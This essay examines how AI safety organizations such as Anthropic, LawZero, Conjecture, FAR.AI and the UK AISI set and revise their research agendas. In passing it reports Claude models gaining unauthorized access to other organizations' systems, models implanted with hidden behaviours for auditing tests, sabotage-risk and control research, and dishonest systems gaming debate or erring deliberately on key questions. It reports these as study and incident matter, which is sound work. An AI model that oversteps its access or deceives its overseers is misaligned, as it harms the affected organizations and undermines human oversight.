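| Direction in 2023 | Visible work in 2025 and 2026 |
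|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Still has its own team, with 35 posts |
| Scalable oversight | Continued, including work on training strong models with weak supervision |
| Process-oriented learning | No team or blog entry with this name |
| Understanding generalization | Grew, and now overlaps with work on Claude's character |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Grew into auditing, sabotage tests and monitoring |
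| Societal impacts and evaluations | Now spread over several teams, including Societal Impacts (25 posts), Economics (26) and Frontier Red Team (38) |

The clearest growth is in testing. In 2023, Anthropic planned to create dangerous tendencies in small models and study them. In October 2025, it published a report on the risk of sabotage from its deployed models. Of the 19 blog entries from January to July 2026, at least four concern auditing, in which researchers or AI agents look for hidden bad behaviour in a model. One introduces 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours so that others can measure how well their auditing methods work.

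Some of the newer work had no heading of its own in 2023. Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for control, safeguards, character and model welfare. Two of the 2026 blog entries describe AI agents that do alignment research. The study of AI's effects on society has also expanded. The Economics and Societal Impacts teams together have 51 posts, as many as the Alignment team. An agenda Anthropic updated in May 2026 adds questions about how AI spreads through the economy.

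Process-oriented learning is the only one of the six that seems to have disappeared. In 2023, Anthropic thought it might be the most promising way to train safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. The blog has no entry announcing that the work ended. Staff may have abandoned it, absorbed it into ordinary training or continued it under another name. The general idea has survived at Google DeepMind, which has studied MONA, a related method that removes a model's incentive to cheat through multi-step plans.

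Public posts are poor evidence of what staff work on. Anthropic's blog has no entry on debate, one of the oversight methods the company named in 2023. Google DeepMind's team puts most of its amplified-oversight effort into debate experiments, yet it had not published the recent ones by July 2026. Anthropic could likewise have unpublished work on debate or process-oriented learning. A team with many posts may also be small but quick to publish.

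The employee who replied in 2023 predicted more projects aimed at pessimistic scenarios as the easier work progressed. The changes fit that prediction, since much of the auditing and sabotage research is aimed at those scenarios. But Anthropic would need more auditing anyway, because it now has more capable models to release. In 2023 it did not publish how its staff were divided, so outsiders cannot measure how many people it moved or show that evidence about the scenarios was the reason.

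Anthropic probably hasn't learned which scenario holds, either. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment stress-testing team, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he expects the problem to get harder. Jan Leike, who leads another of its alignment teams, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Anthropic has since assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In 2023, it warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour by today's models cannot rule those scenarios out, and the evidence meant to guide the portfolio may arrive very late.

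### Whether a broad portfolio rules anything out

A commenter on Anthropic's post objected that a uniform prior leaves "enough free parameters and wiggle room" to justify whatever the company wants to do. If someone shows that a project would be useless in one scenario, its defenders can point to another. The commenter was mainly attacking Anthropic's decision to train ever larger models, which might be fine if alignment is easy but would be very risky if alignment is nearly impossible.

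The objection is stronger against training larger models than against the research portfolio. An unnecessary interpretability project wastes some people's time, but a larger model could cause the disaster that the safety research was supposed to prevent, so its benefits in the easy scenarios don't justify training it in the hard ones. Anthropic had argued that important safety research requires frontier models, and that its first goal in a pessimistic scenario is to recognize that it is in one. The commenter had read this argument and replied that the company had said little about how it would then warn others.

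Anthropic's case for covering several scenarios is stronger when applied to the research itself. In 2023 it had almost no evidence about which scenario was true, and a narrower list would have implied knowledge that nobody had. Anthropic also gave most research directions a purpose that outsiders can check. If interpretability researchers still cannot distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one after several years, their work will not have done what Anthropic wanted from it in the pessimistic scenarios, even if it has other uses.

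Google DeepMind's 2025 paper shows how a broad plan can still exclude work. The paper states its assumptions and what follows from them, so a reader can see why the team does little on structural risks or on theory that may take decades. A director could also publish rough probabilities, the number of people on each direction and the results that would make her reassign them. Her staff and funders could then see whether she had followed the plan or changed it afterwards to suit a favourite project.

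She would still have to decide whose probabilities to use. Anthropic's average of about a third for each scenario came from a staff that included both optimists and strong pessimists, and few of them may have held the average view.

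## Who should choose: founders and leaders, or the researchers

A director can set the research plan by averaging everybody's estimates, following her own, or letting each researcher follow theirs.

One argument for letting a leader choose is that group scoring can reject unusual ideas that some researchers strongly favor. Suppose five senior researchers rate two proposals from 1 to 10. All five give the familiar one a 6. Two of them give the strange one a 10 and a 9, and the other three each give it a 2. The familiar proposal wins by an average of 6 to 5, although nobody is excited about it. A committee that has to defend its choices to a funder also has reason to prefer the familiar proposal, because the applicants can say in advance what they will do and how to measure it. A leader with a clear view can ignore the average and support the strange proposal until she finds out whether it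 works.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two of them but unanimously disliked the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. One success doesn't show how often reviewers are right to object. Both sides of the dispute can also cite his case, since he was the head of a laboratory and also a researcher who ignored his funder's advice.

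The argument for letting researchers choose is that they see more of the evidence than leaders do. Researchers see the failed runs and know when a result appears only with one lucky setting, while the director sees a summary, often from someone whose job depends on the project.

Hiring researchers who share a director's beliefs can make this worse. Suppose she thinks a project has an even chance of working. If it is failing, a candid researcher will tell her so 80 percent of the time, but one hired for sharing her beliefs will do so only 20 percent of the time. Neither will report failure if the project is working. If the researcher reports no failure, she should be 83 percent confident in the project with the candid researcher but only 56 percent with the like-minded one, so a director surrounded by people who share her beliefs may find their silence too reassuring.

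Researchers can fool themselves too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and the founder of LawZero, wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he had long minimized colleagues' warnings about AI because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was appealing to employees of AI companies, but anyone who has spent years on a safety agenda has a similar motive to believe in it. Letting researchers choose gives the decision to people closer to the evidence, though they still have that motive.

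### Two founder-led organizations

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with more than 15 researchers and himself as president and scientific director (LawZero, 2025). The organization said that its scientific direction was based on research and methods he led. The team works on "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own.

Its developers would train it to distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that it explains what people write without adopting their aims. They would never reward it for the effects of its answers, which should give it no reason to manipulate anyone. Separate code would handle actions such as searching the web, and a guardrail would withhold any answer that seemed too risky. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated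 conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

As scientific director, Bengio is best placed to start or stop a project at LawZero, but its board can overrule him. According to Goldman (2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*), the board's members include Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Bengio himself. Bengio wants the board's help with decisions that are "not just technical", such as whom to work with and how to share the results. Of the four, only he is an AI researcher. The others may be well qualified to prevent misuse of Scientist AI, but they would probably depend on him to tell them if it was failing.

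Funders also have some power. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, as reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's AI minister praised Scientist AI by name, so LawZero would now find it awkward to announce that it was giving up the idea.

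LawZero protects an unusual idea in the way that supporters of strong leaders want. Bengio told Goldman that he was "very confident" researchers could build AI without hidden goals, and admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risks share his optimism. A committee of those people might not have funded him. But his confidence came from his own work at LawZero, so it is weak evidence for anyone else. The mathematical argument is more useful to outsiders because they can dispute its conditions without working at LawZero.

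Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy and two co-founders introduced in 2022, changed its agenda much sooner. Its staff at first pursued several lines of work, including interpretability and an early trial of sparse autoencoders. In February 2023, less than a year after the launch, *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) announced a "new primary safety proposal and research direction". Conjecture now aimed to build systems whose limits people can predict, as a simpler step towards fully solving alignment.

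In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader asked what the idea would amount to in practice and guessed that it meant a lot of mechanistic interpretability. Another asked whether such systems could compete with ordinary deep learning. A committee would have asked the same questions before assigning any staff. Leahy and his colleagues could assign staff first and work out the answers later, which gives an idea time to develop but also makes it hard to show that it has failed.

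Conjecture's later material keeps the name Cognitive Emulation, but the work is more concrete and closer to a commercial product. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* proposes training language models for specific tasks, using them sparingly as components, and automating real workflows before moving on to harder ones.

The 2023 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* introduced Leahy as Conjecture's chief executive and co-founder. As chief executive, he can start or stop a project, subject to his co-founders and the company's investors. Staff who disagree can argue or leave. Conjecture also reviewed research before publication under a policy on hazardous information, so its leaders influenced how much of its work outsiders could check.

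Bengio has kept the same agenda through LawZero's first year, while Conjecture's founders replaced theirs within a year. Redwood Research's leaders have also moved staff off work that the leaders themselves had chosen. An organization controlled by its founders can therefore still change its agenda, but whether it does depends on one or two people's willingness to change their minds.

### Two organizations with several directions

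In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell strongly believes that machines should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. But CHAI's professors run their own groups, and their doctoral students have worked on subjects well outside that idea.

A student at CHAI can usually start a project once an adviser agrees. The adviser can end it by withdrawing support, or a funder by not renewing a grant. Russell can influence colleagues through admissions, money and argument, but he cannot order a tenured professor to stop. The same freedom means that if one project suddenly looked much better than the rest, nobody could assign six more people to it the next week.

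Conference reviewers also influence what academic researchers choose to work on, while a founder can ignore them. Students need publications to graduate and find jobs, so a student might reasonably avoid a problem that would take six years and might yield nothing publishable. Letting researchers choose instead of a director can therefore bring back the preference for low-risk work that is easy to evaluate.

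FAR.AI is a non-profit that Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins started in 2022. Gleave had studied at CHAI, where he and his co-authors trained simulated players to beat opponents by confusing them rather than by playing well. Researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere later used a similar approach to beat a very strong Go program. FAR.AI has also worked on interpretability and on testing language models.

FAR.AI's leaders employ its researchers, so they can start and stop projects in a way that CHAI's director cannot. Project leads probably make most of the detailed choices, as they do in most research groups. But a director can divide researchers among several agendas without their input, so FAR.AI is a clearer example of running several agendas than of letting researchers choose them.

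A leader who stays close to the experiments loses less information. In the FAR.AI-hosted talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind team lead explained a change of direction by pointing to the team's comparisons of methods. The team's members did not all draw the same conclusions from those comparisons. But a leader can follow only a few projects this closely, so the approach suits small teams best.

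### Whether anyone can rank agendas in advance

Who chooses would matter less if experts could reliably say which agendas will work, because a leader and a committee could consult the same list. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made such a list. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate up to 105 areas of technical research between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 53 responded, roughly half of whom worked in academia. The organizers asked them to rate areas they knew, and they rated about five each.

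Respondents rated areas for importance and tractability on a five-point scale. Importance meant how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

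The table shows three areas with strong agreement and the two with the most disagreement. Variance measures how far ratings spread around their average. It is zero if everybody gives the same rating and around 4 if half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5.

| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Rank of 76 | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 6 | 0.29 |
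| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 | 0.44 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 | 2.56 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 | 2.80 |

Experts disagreed most about the area closest to LawZero's agenda, and a committee that followed the ranking would fund 44 other areas first. The area's description includes "Bayesian oracles", systems that answer questions by weighing hypotheses, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bengio and others as an example of the work. Seven ratings of 5, two of 4, one of 2 and two of 1 would produce the importance figures in the table. If the actual ratings were similar, most experts who rated the area thought it very important and a few thought it nearly useless.

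The five areas the experts agreed on most strongly all involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. O'Brien and colleagues note that such areas tend to have concrete objectives and a clear path to implementation. This fits the complaint that committees favour legible projects. But clear objectives also make work easier to finish, so the experts may have been right about these areas. The two-year limit also counted against slower research.

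The ranking is shaky. The top area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from only three people. An ordinary sampling error of half a point in average importance would move verifiable architectures from 45th to 31st. The organizers also recruited largely from first authors in each area, so many respondents may have rated their own field. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this raised the scores.

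The survey also measures what experts believed in early 2025, and nobody has yet checked those beliefs against the results each area produced. For now, a director could use the averages to find work that few experts would object to, and the variances to find areas where it might be useful to ask experts why they disagree.

### Freedom and early failure in biology

Azoulay and colleagues provide better evidence about results, though from biomedical research. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organization that funds "people, not projects". Its appointments typically last five years, and its investigators can change direction whenever they like. The standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project.

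The comparison covered 73 HHMI investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed other funding, mostly from the NIH. The economists dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They weighted the rest so the groups had similar records before the appointments, then compared how each scientist's output changed.

Appointment as an HHMI investigator was associated with 39 percent more papers overall, 55 percent more among the most-cited 5 percent in their field, and 97 percent more among the most-cited 1 percent. The investigators also failed more often, publishing about 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. This supports the idea that they took more risks, because a programme that merely picked future stars would be less likely to produce extra failures.

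The largest figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 23 to 215 percent based on its standard error. The paper's other estimation methods give figures from 44 to 162 percent. The blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubted that the model could expand far beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that it could expand that far, partly because HHMI's feedback takes a lot of eminent scientists' time. They could not rule out that HHMI's judges recognize people who are about to branch out anyway. HHMI investigators also had more money, and they did not publish more per dollar than the NIH-funded scientists.

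HHMI limits the freedom it gives researchers. The first review is fairly lenient: HHMI ended 15.5 percent of appointments, and past output did not predict who passed. At the second review, output mattered a great deal, and HHMI ended 28 percent. This resembles a model by Manso, one of the three economists, in which people explore most when their funder tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives good feedback. The funder also has to promise not to end funding early, even when ending it would look sensible.

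The study doesn't show that founders should decide. An HHMI investigator typically leads a group of 10 to 25 people, and the study measured what happened when a funder left the investigator alone. It did not examine whether the investigator did the same for the group's students and technicians. At LawZero, the results would support patience from the board and funders towards Bengio, but they would support freedom for his researchers only if the same effect holds for people working under an investigator.

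Not every safety group would have time to benefit, either. HHMI investigators began to outperform the comparison group only after four or five years, so this evidence is less relevant to a director who expects to have three years.

### Sharing the decision

A leader can keep control of most resources and let researchers control the rest. The director with twelve researchers might assign nine herself and reserve three for projects that her staff choose and she doubts. She would agree not to cancel those projects before a fixed date and to give them their share of compute, since withholding it would also stop them. This arrangement would waste up to a quarter of the group's effort if her judgement is better than her staff's, but it would also give her a way to test whether it is. The main practical problem is that three people may be too few for the project they choose.

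An organization could also have its committee fund any proposal that two of five reviewers strongly support, rather than those with the highest average scores. This would fund the strange proposal with scores of 10 and 9. The organization would need to limit how many such votes each reviewer gets a year, or colleagues could trade them and fund everything.

An organization could have one person decide which projects to start and others decide which to stop. A founder's conviction helps at the start, when there is little evidence, but becomes a problem once results arrive. HHMI invites eminent scientists from outside its own programme to its reviews and pays investigators for two more years if it ends their appointments. A safety organization could let its leader start projects, then have outsiders examine the raw results on an agreed date. Guaranteeing staff six months' pay and another project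 afterwards would make it easier for them to admit failure.

Resolution plans to give its research directors autonomy, which would move authority down one level. Researchers under those directors could still face the same problem in a smaller group, particularly if each director hires people who share one view.

Comparing success rates would be the most direct way to settle the dispute, but it would require many projects. Suppose 20 percent of leader-chosen projects succeed and 30 percent of researcher-chosen ones do. A standard statistical test would need about 290 projects of each type for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and the field has only about 70 agendas. If the rates were 10 and 40 percent, about 30 of each would be enough, so several organizations that pooled their records could detect a very large difference. They would also have to record rejected proposals,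 and ideally draw lots among the projects that leaders doubted, because otherwise the leaders' favourites might succeed only because they got the best staff.

The claim that leaders hear bad news late is easier to test. Every three months, an organization could ask its leaders and researchers to estimate, anonymously and separately, the chance that each project will reach its next goal. If the researchers' estimates regularly fall months before the leaders' do, and the projects then miss their goals, researchers should have more power to stop work. If both groups' estimates fall together, leaders are missing little information, and the argument for letting researchers choose would have to be that they have better ideas.

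## How government institutes set and revise their research programmes

Ministers also have a say in which research a government institute does. Supporters argue that such an institute should choose its research according to public need, and should work on severe risks where it has access, authority or knowledge that others lack. For example, a university group cannot compare a model's advice about biological weapons with classified intelligence, and an AI company has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests.

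The UK institute, AISI, has publicly explained its choices several times since 2023, so outsiders can follow how its programme changed under three prime ministers.

### The founding plan

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Conservative government gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It pointed out that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody else could verify the results. It also argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

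Besides testing, AISI would do research that academics and companies could not do or were not doing. This resembles Krakovna's rule of filling gaps in the field. Under either rule, AISI should leave a subject once enough other people take it up.

The early tests would cover four areas: abilities that help people cause harm, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Ministers defined effects on society broadly, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to trust in institutions. Possible research projects included tools for finding bias in training data and ways to reduce "filter bubbles", in which a personalized assistant mostly shows people what they already agree with.

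AISI could not block a model's release, and it would not certify any system as safe. It therefore depended on companies to cooperate and on officials to listen. Under the plan, it could change its activities as AI developed, as long as they still served its mission.

### Three revisions in 2025

In February 2025, seven months after Labour came to power, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. It would also start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and study ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten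 days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" the institute's focus.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent a year building tests of what models can do, according to its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. In March, it announced that it would expand its research on reducing the risks, because the gap between AI's abilities and the available protections was growing fast.

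Three AISI teams would do this work. The Safeguards Analysis team studies how to stop people misusing AI, but such safeguards are not designed to resist an AI system that deliberately works against them. The Control team prepares for such systems, though AISI does not expect the team's methods to stay reliable above a certain level of AI capability. The Alignment team therefore looks for ways to build systems that would not try to cause harm. Having all three teams is a hedge against different rates of progress. If AI improves slowly, safeguards and control may be enough for years, but if it improves quickly, AISI will need the Alignment team's results.

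The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its selection criteria in May. *Our Research Agenda* gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and solutions that a government-backed research organization is best placed to deliver. AISI also considers whether a government should do the work, whereas Anthropic had sorted its research by how hard alignment might turn out to be. AISI's criteria have no published weights, so it is unclear how it would choose between a moderate risk that only a state can study and a larger one that universities could study too.

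The agenda covers six risk domains:

- Cyber misuse, where people use AI to carry out or support cyberattacks. AISI had built more than 80 automated tests, and it also has security experts work with a model to see how much help they can get from it.
- Dual-use science, where abilities that help scientists could also help somebody cause harm. AISI withholds the details of this work.
- Criminal misuse. Researchers send models many differently worded requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and measure how often the models give substantial help.
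- Autonomous systems, which might cause harm without meaningful human oversight. A set of 50 tasks tests the abilities that a model would need to copy itself across the internet.
- Societal resilience, which covers the effects of widespread use, such as overreliance on AI or unstable markets.
- Human influence, where AI persuades, deceives or manipulates people. In one study, people and chatbots play a game in which a "detective" must work out whether another player is lying.

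AISI also does general research that helps in several domains. One team works on the science of evaluations, which includes checking AISI's own methods and claims. Another tries to draw out a model's full abilities through better prompts, tools and further training. A model can look safe just because its testers used it badly, and a minister who relied on that test would underestimate the risk.

### Whether the work changed

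The founding plan and the 2025 documents differ in several ways:

| Subject | November 2023 | By May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Early priority for tests | Cyber misuse and dual-use science are separate domains |
| Loss of control | Early priority for tests | A risk domain, with further research on control and alignment |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the plans for tests and research | Outside the institute's focus |
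| Crime | Cybercrime appears as one example of misuse | A separate domain and team |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of two testing areas | A separate domain |
| Wider effects on society | Early priority, with an emphasis on existing harms | A new research activity, with an emphasis on large-scale disruption |
| Ways to reduce risk | Neglected approaches to safer AI | Three research teams and several grant schemes |

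Kyle's statement was fairly accurate about the institute's existing projects but not about its remit. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming, and none of their titles mentions bias. Most concern tests, safeguards, partnerships or safety cases. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, also said at the time that it had focused on security from the start. Ministers therefore seem to have cancelled planned research more than active research, although the institute may have had unpublished projects on bias.

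When AISI announced its new name, it also announced a new team, and within three months it had added work on societal resilience and expanded its research on reducing risks. Some of this work was planned or started before the renaming, so the renaming is a poor guide to when the programme changed. AISI was already planning to sketch safety cases in August 2024, and it began offering grants for research on AI's effects on society that October.

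The published criteria could justify dropping research on bias, since many academics already study it and most tests for it need neither secret information nor an unreleased model. But AISI published these criteria three months after the government's decision, so they don't show why ministers made it. The criteria also don't clearly support some of the work on child sexual abuse images, since people can make such images with far less advanced models. Legal authority is a stronger reason for a state institute to do that work, because outside researchers cannot freely test whether a model will produce illegal material.

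After the UK government renamed AISI, the institute expanded its research on loss of control and alignment, which include some of safety researchers' most serious worries. That doesn't fit well with the common suspicion, expressed in the headline of eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, that the institute was putting innovation ahead of safety. The government had encouraged this suspicion by announcing the new name and an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth in the same press release.

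### Choosing problems by sketching a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in industries such as nuclear power write them for regulators. AISI's researchers write unfinished safety cases for AI systems that don't exist yet, to find out which parts of the argument nobody can support.

*UK AISI's Alignment Team*, from the AI Security Institute, describes how the team chooses what to study. Researchers start with a promising proposal for making AI safe and list the claims that must all be true for it to work. They identify the claims without enough evidence and turn these gaps into problems that a specialist in another field can understand without learning the whole proposal. They then look for suitable specialists who don't yet work on alignment and offer to fund them.

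The team's first sketch was for debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. A developer who relied on debate to train an honest system would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems behave similarly after release.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

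A known weakness of the second claim is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to find the flaw. This problem is suited to complexity theorists, who study how much computation a task requires. The first claim would fail if a system avoided trying certain behaviours during training, because the training could then neither reward nor discourage them. AISI suggests that learning theorists work on this. Human judges may also make the same mistake repeatedly, and cognitive scientists know more about such mistakes than most AI researchers do.

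The fourth claim shows how a sketch can reveal a gap that an average score hides. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer once in 10,000 questions. If the errors are random, that error rate may be acceptable for many uses. But a very capable system might deliberately make its errors on the questions that matter most.

A director can also use a sketch to judge where extra effort is worth most. Suppose an argument needs four claims, and researchers have a 90 percent chance of establishing each of the first three and a 40 percent chance of establishing the fourth. If these chances are independent, the argument has a 29 percent chance of holding. Raising the fourth claim's chance to 50 percent would increase that to 36 percent, but making one of the other claims certain would increase it only to 32 percent. Without the sketch, the director might prefer a project on one of the stronger claims because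 it is more likely to succeed.

Clear subproblems let different groups work at the same time. One of AISI's subproblems is to find the situations that would make a model behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on this without explaining the whole network, and debate researchers can assume for now that somebody will solve it. AISI thinks most of the theoretical questions it has found are independent enough to be worked on in parallel, and that they could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment. Dividing the work this way helps with understaffed agendas, provided that the results can be combined afterwards.

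AISI's other teams use sketches differently. The Autonomous Systems team uses them to identify abilities that would defeat current protections, then builds tests for those abilities, so a sketch can lead to a new measurement as well as a new safety method.

The method finds gaps in one proposal, but its main limit is that it doesn't show whether another would have been better. AISI began with honesty because it considers honesty necessary for the safety of superintelligent systems and easier to define than other goals. But Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, was also lead author on the 2018 paper that proposed debate. An institute led by an expert on a different method might have sketched that method first.

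A commenter on the team's post did not expect debate to work but thought several of the subproblems would be useful anyway. They had more doubts about "systematic human error", arguing that in a detailed enough model it could include almost any error, and that researchers could not fully define such a broad idea before using it. A member of AISI's team replied that the protocol could assume people are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and report uncertainty when that many errors could change the answer. The team member added that, after the exercise, they suspected that systems avoiding certain behaviours in training were a larger part of the alignment problem than they had thought.

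### The Alignment Project

AISI's own alignment researchers began with honesty and mathematical guarantees, but its grants cover a wider range. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project in July 2025, with more than £15 million in funding. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, five times the maximum from the Challenge Fund AISI set up that March. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors would consider investing in companies with commercial ideas for alignment.

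The backers include Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, two British public research funders and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. By February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had raised the total to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. If all the money went to those projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each, but the actual average is probably lower because AISI expected to open another round that summer.

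The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* groups questions by academic discipline so that specialists can find their own field, and orders them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Applicants can also propose work outside the list, and AISI suggests consulting lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Some fields have much longer descriptions than others, which AISI attributes mostly to its own and its collaborators' past work rather than to importance. Applicants will still find it easier to write proposals for the best-described problems, so the portfolio may unintentionally lean towards AISI's interests.

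Grants let AISI support many small agendas without hiring a team for each. They also make an agenda easier to stop, because a project can end when its grant does, while a permanent team would need other work. But AISI cannot move a grantee to a more promising problem halfway through the year, as it could with its own staff.

The fund also brings AISI closer to groups with an interest in its decisions. Anthropic supports the fund while AISI tests Anthropic's models. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero, and Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research. Both have their own agendas to promote. AISI needs advisers like them who can judge the proposals, but the results would be easier to trust if it published how it handles conflicts of interest.

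### The United States and Singapore

In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), giving more weight to innovation and competition with other countries. CAISI kept the institute's voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems, including searching for hidden backdoors, and to oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies.

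The institutes' joint work reflects the newer priorities. In July 2026, they published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The assessment gave US officials information about a competitor, which was not the purpose of the 2024 tests, though one test is limited evidence about a whole programme.

By November 2026, the American body had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), it receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. On that budget it could probably run tests in a few areas but would struggle to support anything like AISI's six domains, three mitigation teams and grants. A small institute's budget may therefore shape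 its range of research more than its mission does.

*Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is an international statement of research priorities, available on the website of Singapore's institute. It followed a meeting of scientists in May 2026. The 14 members of its steering committee come from Singapore, China and North America, and nearly all of them work at universities, research institutes or non-profits. Contributors took part as individuals, so no minister can change the priorities by instructing them. But the committee cannot assign staff or money to the priorities, so somebody in each country still has to decide which ones to fund.

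The UK, US and Singaporean institutes also belong to an international network with members in ten places, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. The AI Security Institute (2026) reported in July that the network had completed its first guide to good testing practice. Shared testing methods would let one country reuse another's results, so a small institute could do more work on subjects its partners neglect.

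### Ministers, access and secrecy

Elected governments have a stronger claim to choose risks on the public's behalf than a founder or a private funder, because voters can remove them and Parliament can question them. A state institute can also put its findings directly in front of people with the power to act, which no independent research group could count on. In November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham presented their conclusions to a committee of MPs and promised to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency.

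The same closeness means that AISI's work can change when a minister's priorities change. Burnham had paid little attention to AI when he took office in July 2026. That month, the UK government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham was breaking up (*Machinery of Government changes*). A new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office would promote AI for economic growth and public services. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the taskforce on security. The role lets her raise safety concerns early, but it also ties a leader of the institute that tests AI to a body that promotes it.

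Burnham's later interest has brought AISI more money and more work. In October, the government promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The new lab may take over some biological work or add to it. The following month, Burnham asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These are reasonable jobs for a state institute, but the people who can write technical standards are often those who would otherwise be doing research.

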